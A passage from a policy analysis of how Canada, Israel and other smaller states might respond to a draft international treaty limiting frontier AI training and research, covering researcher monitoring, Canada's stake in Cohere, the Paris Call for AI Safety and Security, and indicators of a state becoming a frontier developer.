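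The United States could also restrict its own citizens. Its export rules of October 2022 barred Americans, wherever they lived, from helping certain Chinese chip factories without a licence. A similar rule for AI research would deter many Americans but would have less effect on the many foreign researchers in American laboratories, including Canadians and Israelis who could go home.

If the host country signed the draft treaty, it could no longer be a refuge for prohibited research, because members may not fund, host, supervise or teach it. Scher and colleagues wrote this rule partly for work divided between countries, such as a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Safe Superintelligence already has a similar structure, with researchers in Tel Aviv and American chips. If the United States signed and Israel did not, the Tel Aviv office could keep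 its researchers but might lose access to its chips.

Some researchers may move to Canada for the opposite reason. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (October 2026) urged employees who care most about safety to resign. He accepted that people inside those companies have more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that their safety work doesn't slow the race enough. He offered LawZero as a place they could work.

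The objection to Bengio's appeal is that companies would keep the staff who worry least. It could also bring people with frontier experience to Montreal, where Canada lacks them most. LawZero plans to have them do safety research, but they could change employers and use the same skills to build more capable models.

LawZero's plans might also conflict with a strict treaty. Its public funding could cover enough chip time to train a model with about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty. The treaty's technical body could grant an exception for safety work, but the United States and China could each veto that exception.

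### Why limits on research would affect these states most

Canada has almost 5% of the AI specialists that Zeki counts outside China but, by a generous estimate, only 1.6% of the world's AI compute. Limits on chips would therefore apply to at most a few dozen Canadian sites, while limits on research could affect thousands of people. A university group in Montreal or Zurich that never trained anything above 10²² FLOP could ignore the training limits but would still have to comply with a ban on better training methods for general-purpose models.

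The draft permits research on particular applications, such as medicine or robotics, if it doesn't advance general abilities. This distinction would be hard to apply. Bengio's group developed the attention mechanism to improve machine translation, and the transformer paper was also about translation. Both would probably have looked like permitted work at the time. A regulator who wanted to block the next advance like the transformer would have to restrict a lot of research that would never lead to anything dangerous.

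Under the draft, larger approved training runs could use only techniques on an official list. The Swiss team would have needed permission for each new technique it used in Apertus, even for a run small enough to be legal.

Governments would also have to monitor people. The draft requires each member to set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalises those who break the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. If a tenth of Canada's 31,450 AI authors and inventors worked close to the banned subjects, the agency would have to monitor about 3,000 people. Many Canadians would object to Chinese officials questioning a professor at Mila, even with a Canadian official present.

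Paying AI researchers could make the limits easier to accept. In 1994 the International Science and Technology Center began paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. Supporting 3,000 AI researchers at an assumed US$150,000 each would cost US$450 million a year. Canada could afford that, though it might reasonably ask the United States and China to share the cost.

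### What a supporter could add

If a smaller state signed, companies trying to escape the agreement could not move there. Its signature would also make the agreement look less like an arrangement between two superpowers, although the draft gives those two nearly all the power. They are the only initial members of the Executive Council, and each can veto decisions. Canada or Switzerland might be invited to discussions but would have no vote.

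These four states' expertise could be more valuable to an agreement than their signatures. Inspectors need to tell a cluster serving an old model from one training a new one, without seeing its owner's secrets. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that could report this reliably, and until then they want inspectors on site. Designing and testing verification methods takes skilled people and modest compute, which suits these states. Their researchers could also staff the inspection teams if the United States and China didn't trust each other's experts.

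Scher and colleagues also mention putting important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if a superpower left the treaty. Canada has the land and electricity for this, but the host would gain physical control of the chips it now lacks. A million H100-equivalents could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about a month, so the other members would need a way to disable the chips remotely before agreeing to the plan.

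### Positions taken in 2026

In September, the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown after a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. *AISN #81* describes the surge in public attention (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that developers must "pace the frontier".

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the leading companies' plan "a cartel by any other name" in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay that Cohere published on 13 September. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to letting a few dominant companies write the rules, set the pace for everyone and obtain exceptions from competition law. He wants standards based on scientific evidence instead.

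Gomez's main precedent is the American market for credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three rating agencies without publishing criteria that a newcomer could meet. The agencies earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they graded. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez also cites a European exemption from 1985 that let car makers control who could sell and service their vehicles, on the ground that cars were complex and dangerous.

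The comparison is convincing against private rules that companies pay chosen evaluators to enforce, but less so against a treaty, because governments would set the limits and could publish the criteria. Companies that jointly slow their work may also have mixed motives. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) considers Anthropic's concern about safety genuine but argues that a slower pace would also solve several business problems for the leading laboratories.

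If only the leading developers slowed down, Cohere would have time to catch up, so Gomez is arguing against something that might help his company. But expensive safety rules written for the largest developers could drive a smaller one like Cohere out of the market. His question about who makes the rules also applies to governments, since the draft treaty would give Canada almost no say in the limits, even if they ended Cohere's ability to train new large models.

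Canada has supported a milder form of coordination. It signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, as did Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Britain and Japan. Israel, Switzerland and Singapore are not on the list, but they may not have refused to sign. The declaration is still open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*.

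Signatories of the Paris Call promise common methods for testing frontier models, faster warnings about serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training. The text sets no limit on training compute or research and no penalty for countries that stay out. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak. Canada's signature therefore shows that it is willing to cooperate on testing, but is little evidence of whether it would accept a ban that covered Cohere.

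Israel has no known position on a slowdown agreement, and its policy points towards building more AI. In August Benjamin Netanyahu launched a national AI programme and promised that Israel would be "a global power", according to Israel National News' *Netanyahu launches national AI program* (2026). On the day of the Paris Call, the head of the National AI Directorate, Erez Askal, warned that countries could lose much of their sovereignty to foreign AI companies within five to seven years. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns* reports that he wants Israeli AI and data centres for critical services, and partnerships with the leading foreign companies.

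Askal's directorate started with 120 million shekels and 20 positions, which is enough to coordinate policy but not to train a frontier model. The government wants to do more than its budget allows, but Askal's examples of electricity, water and healthcare don't require the most capable model in the world.

Israel's record on nuclear weapons gives treaty drafters a reason for caution. Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues list it among the countries that acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty. They also cite Israel's air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for using force to stop a dangerous technology. Israel might want strict limits on its enemies while rejecting inspections of its own military computers. The draft agreement allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which might make it easier for Israel to sign but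 harder for others to trust the results.

### Does Ottawa's stake in Cohere make Canada more likely to resist?

The money at risk is small for a national government. Even if the whole C$1.6 billion became worthless, Canada would lose about 0.05% of one year's national income. Jobs and prestige probably matter more. Ministers who have presented Cohere as a national success would find it awkward to sign a treaty that stopped the company from training new models.

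How much Cohere would lose depends on the limits. Under the draft, it could still train Command A+ on about 670 billion more tokens (10²³ ÷ (6 × 25 billion) ≈ 6.7 × 10¹¹), which is plenty for adapting a model to banks and government offices. The freeze would also stop its stronger competitors from improving, which might suit a company that sells installation and support. Canada would have more reason to resist an agreement that let the leaders keep their best models but stopped Cohere from ever matching them.

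The stake adds a little to Canada's existing means of enforcement. Parliament can ban a training run whether or not the government owns shares. But officials could learn what Cohere is planning from regular progress reports, and the government could threaten to withhold later payments while Parliament was still debating a law. Neither the reports nor the threat would work on a foreign laboratory that moved to Toronto and took no public money.

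### Signs that a state is becoming a frontier developer

| Sign | Level that would matter | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked chips reserved for one developer | more than 100,000 H100-equivalents | Cohere's commitment in Canada would buy about 30,000 by 2030 |
| Power for one developer at one site | more than 100 megawatts | Bell's scheduled sites in British Columbia have 7 to 26 megawatts each |
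| Repeated funding | a second year's budget several times the first | no such plan in any of the four |
| Experienced staff | dozens of people who have run the largest training jobs | a few, mostly working for American companies |
| Training from scratch | a run above 10²⁶ FLOP | Command A, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or less |

Large clusters are the easiest sign to check. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents from their buildings and electricity use. A country trying to become a frontier developer would have to build a cluster at least ten times that size, which would probably be visible a year or more before the first large training run. A cluster that size could also belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers, so analysts would need to find out who had reserved it.

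A high score on a capability index is a weaker sign, because the developer may have started from someone else's open-weight model. Recruitment can be more informative. If thirty people who had run large training jobs at OpenAI or Google joined one laboratory in Tel Aviv within a few months, they would expect to have a very large cluster to use.

A sudden drop in published research can also be a sign of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. This sign is less reliable for AI companies, which now keep much of their work secret for commercial reasons. It would be stronger evidence if university researchers in Zurich or Montreal, whose careers depend on publishing, suddenly stopped writing about how to train large models.
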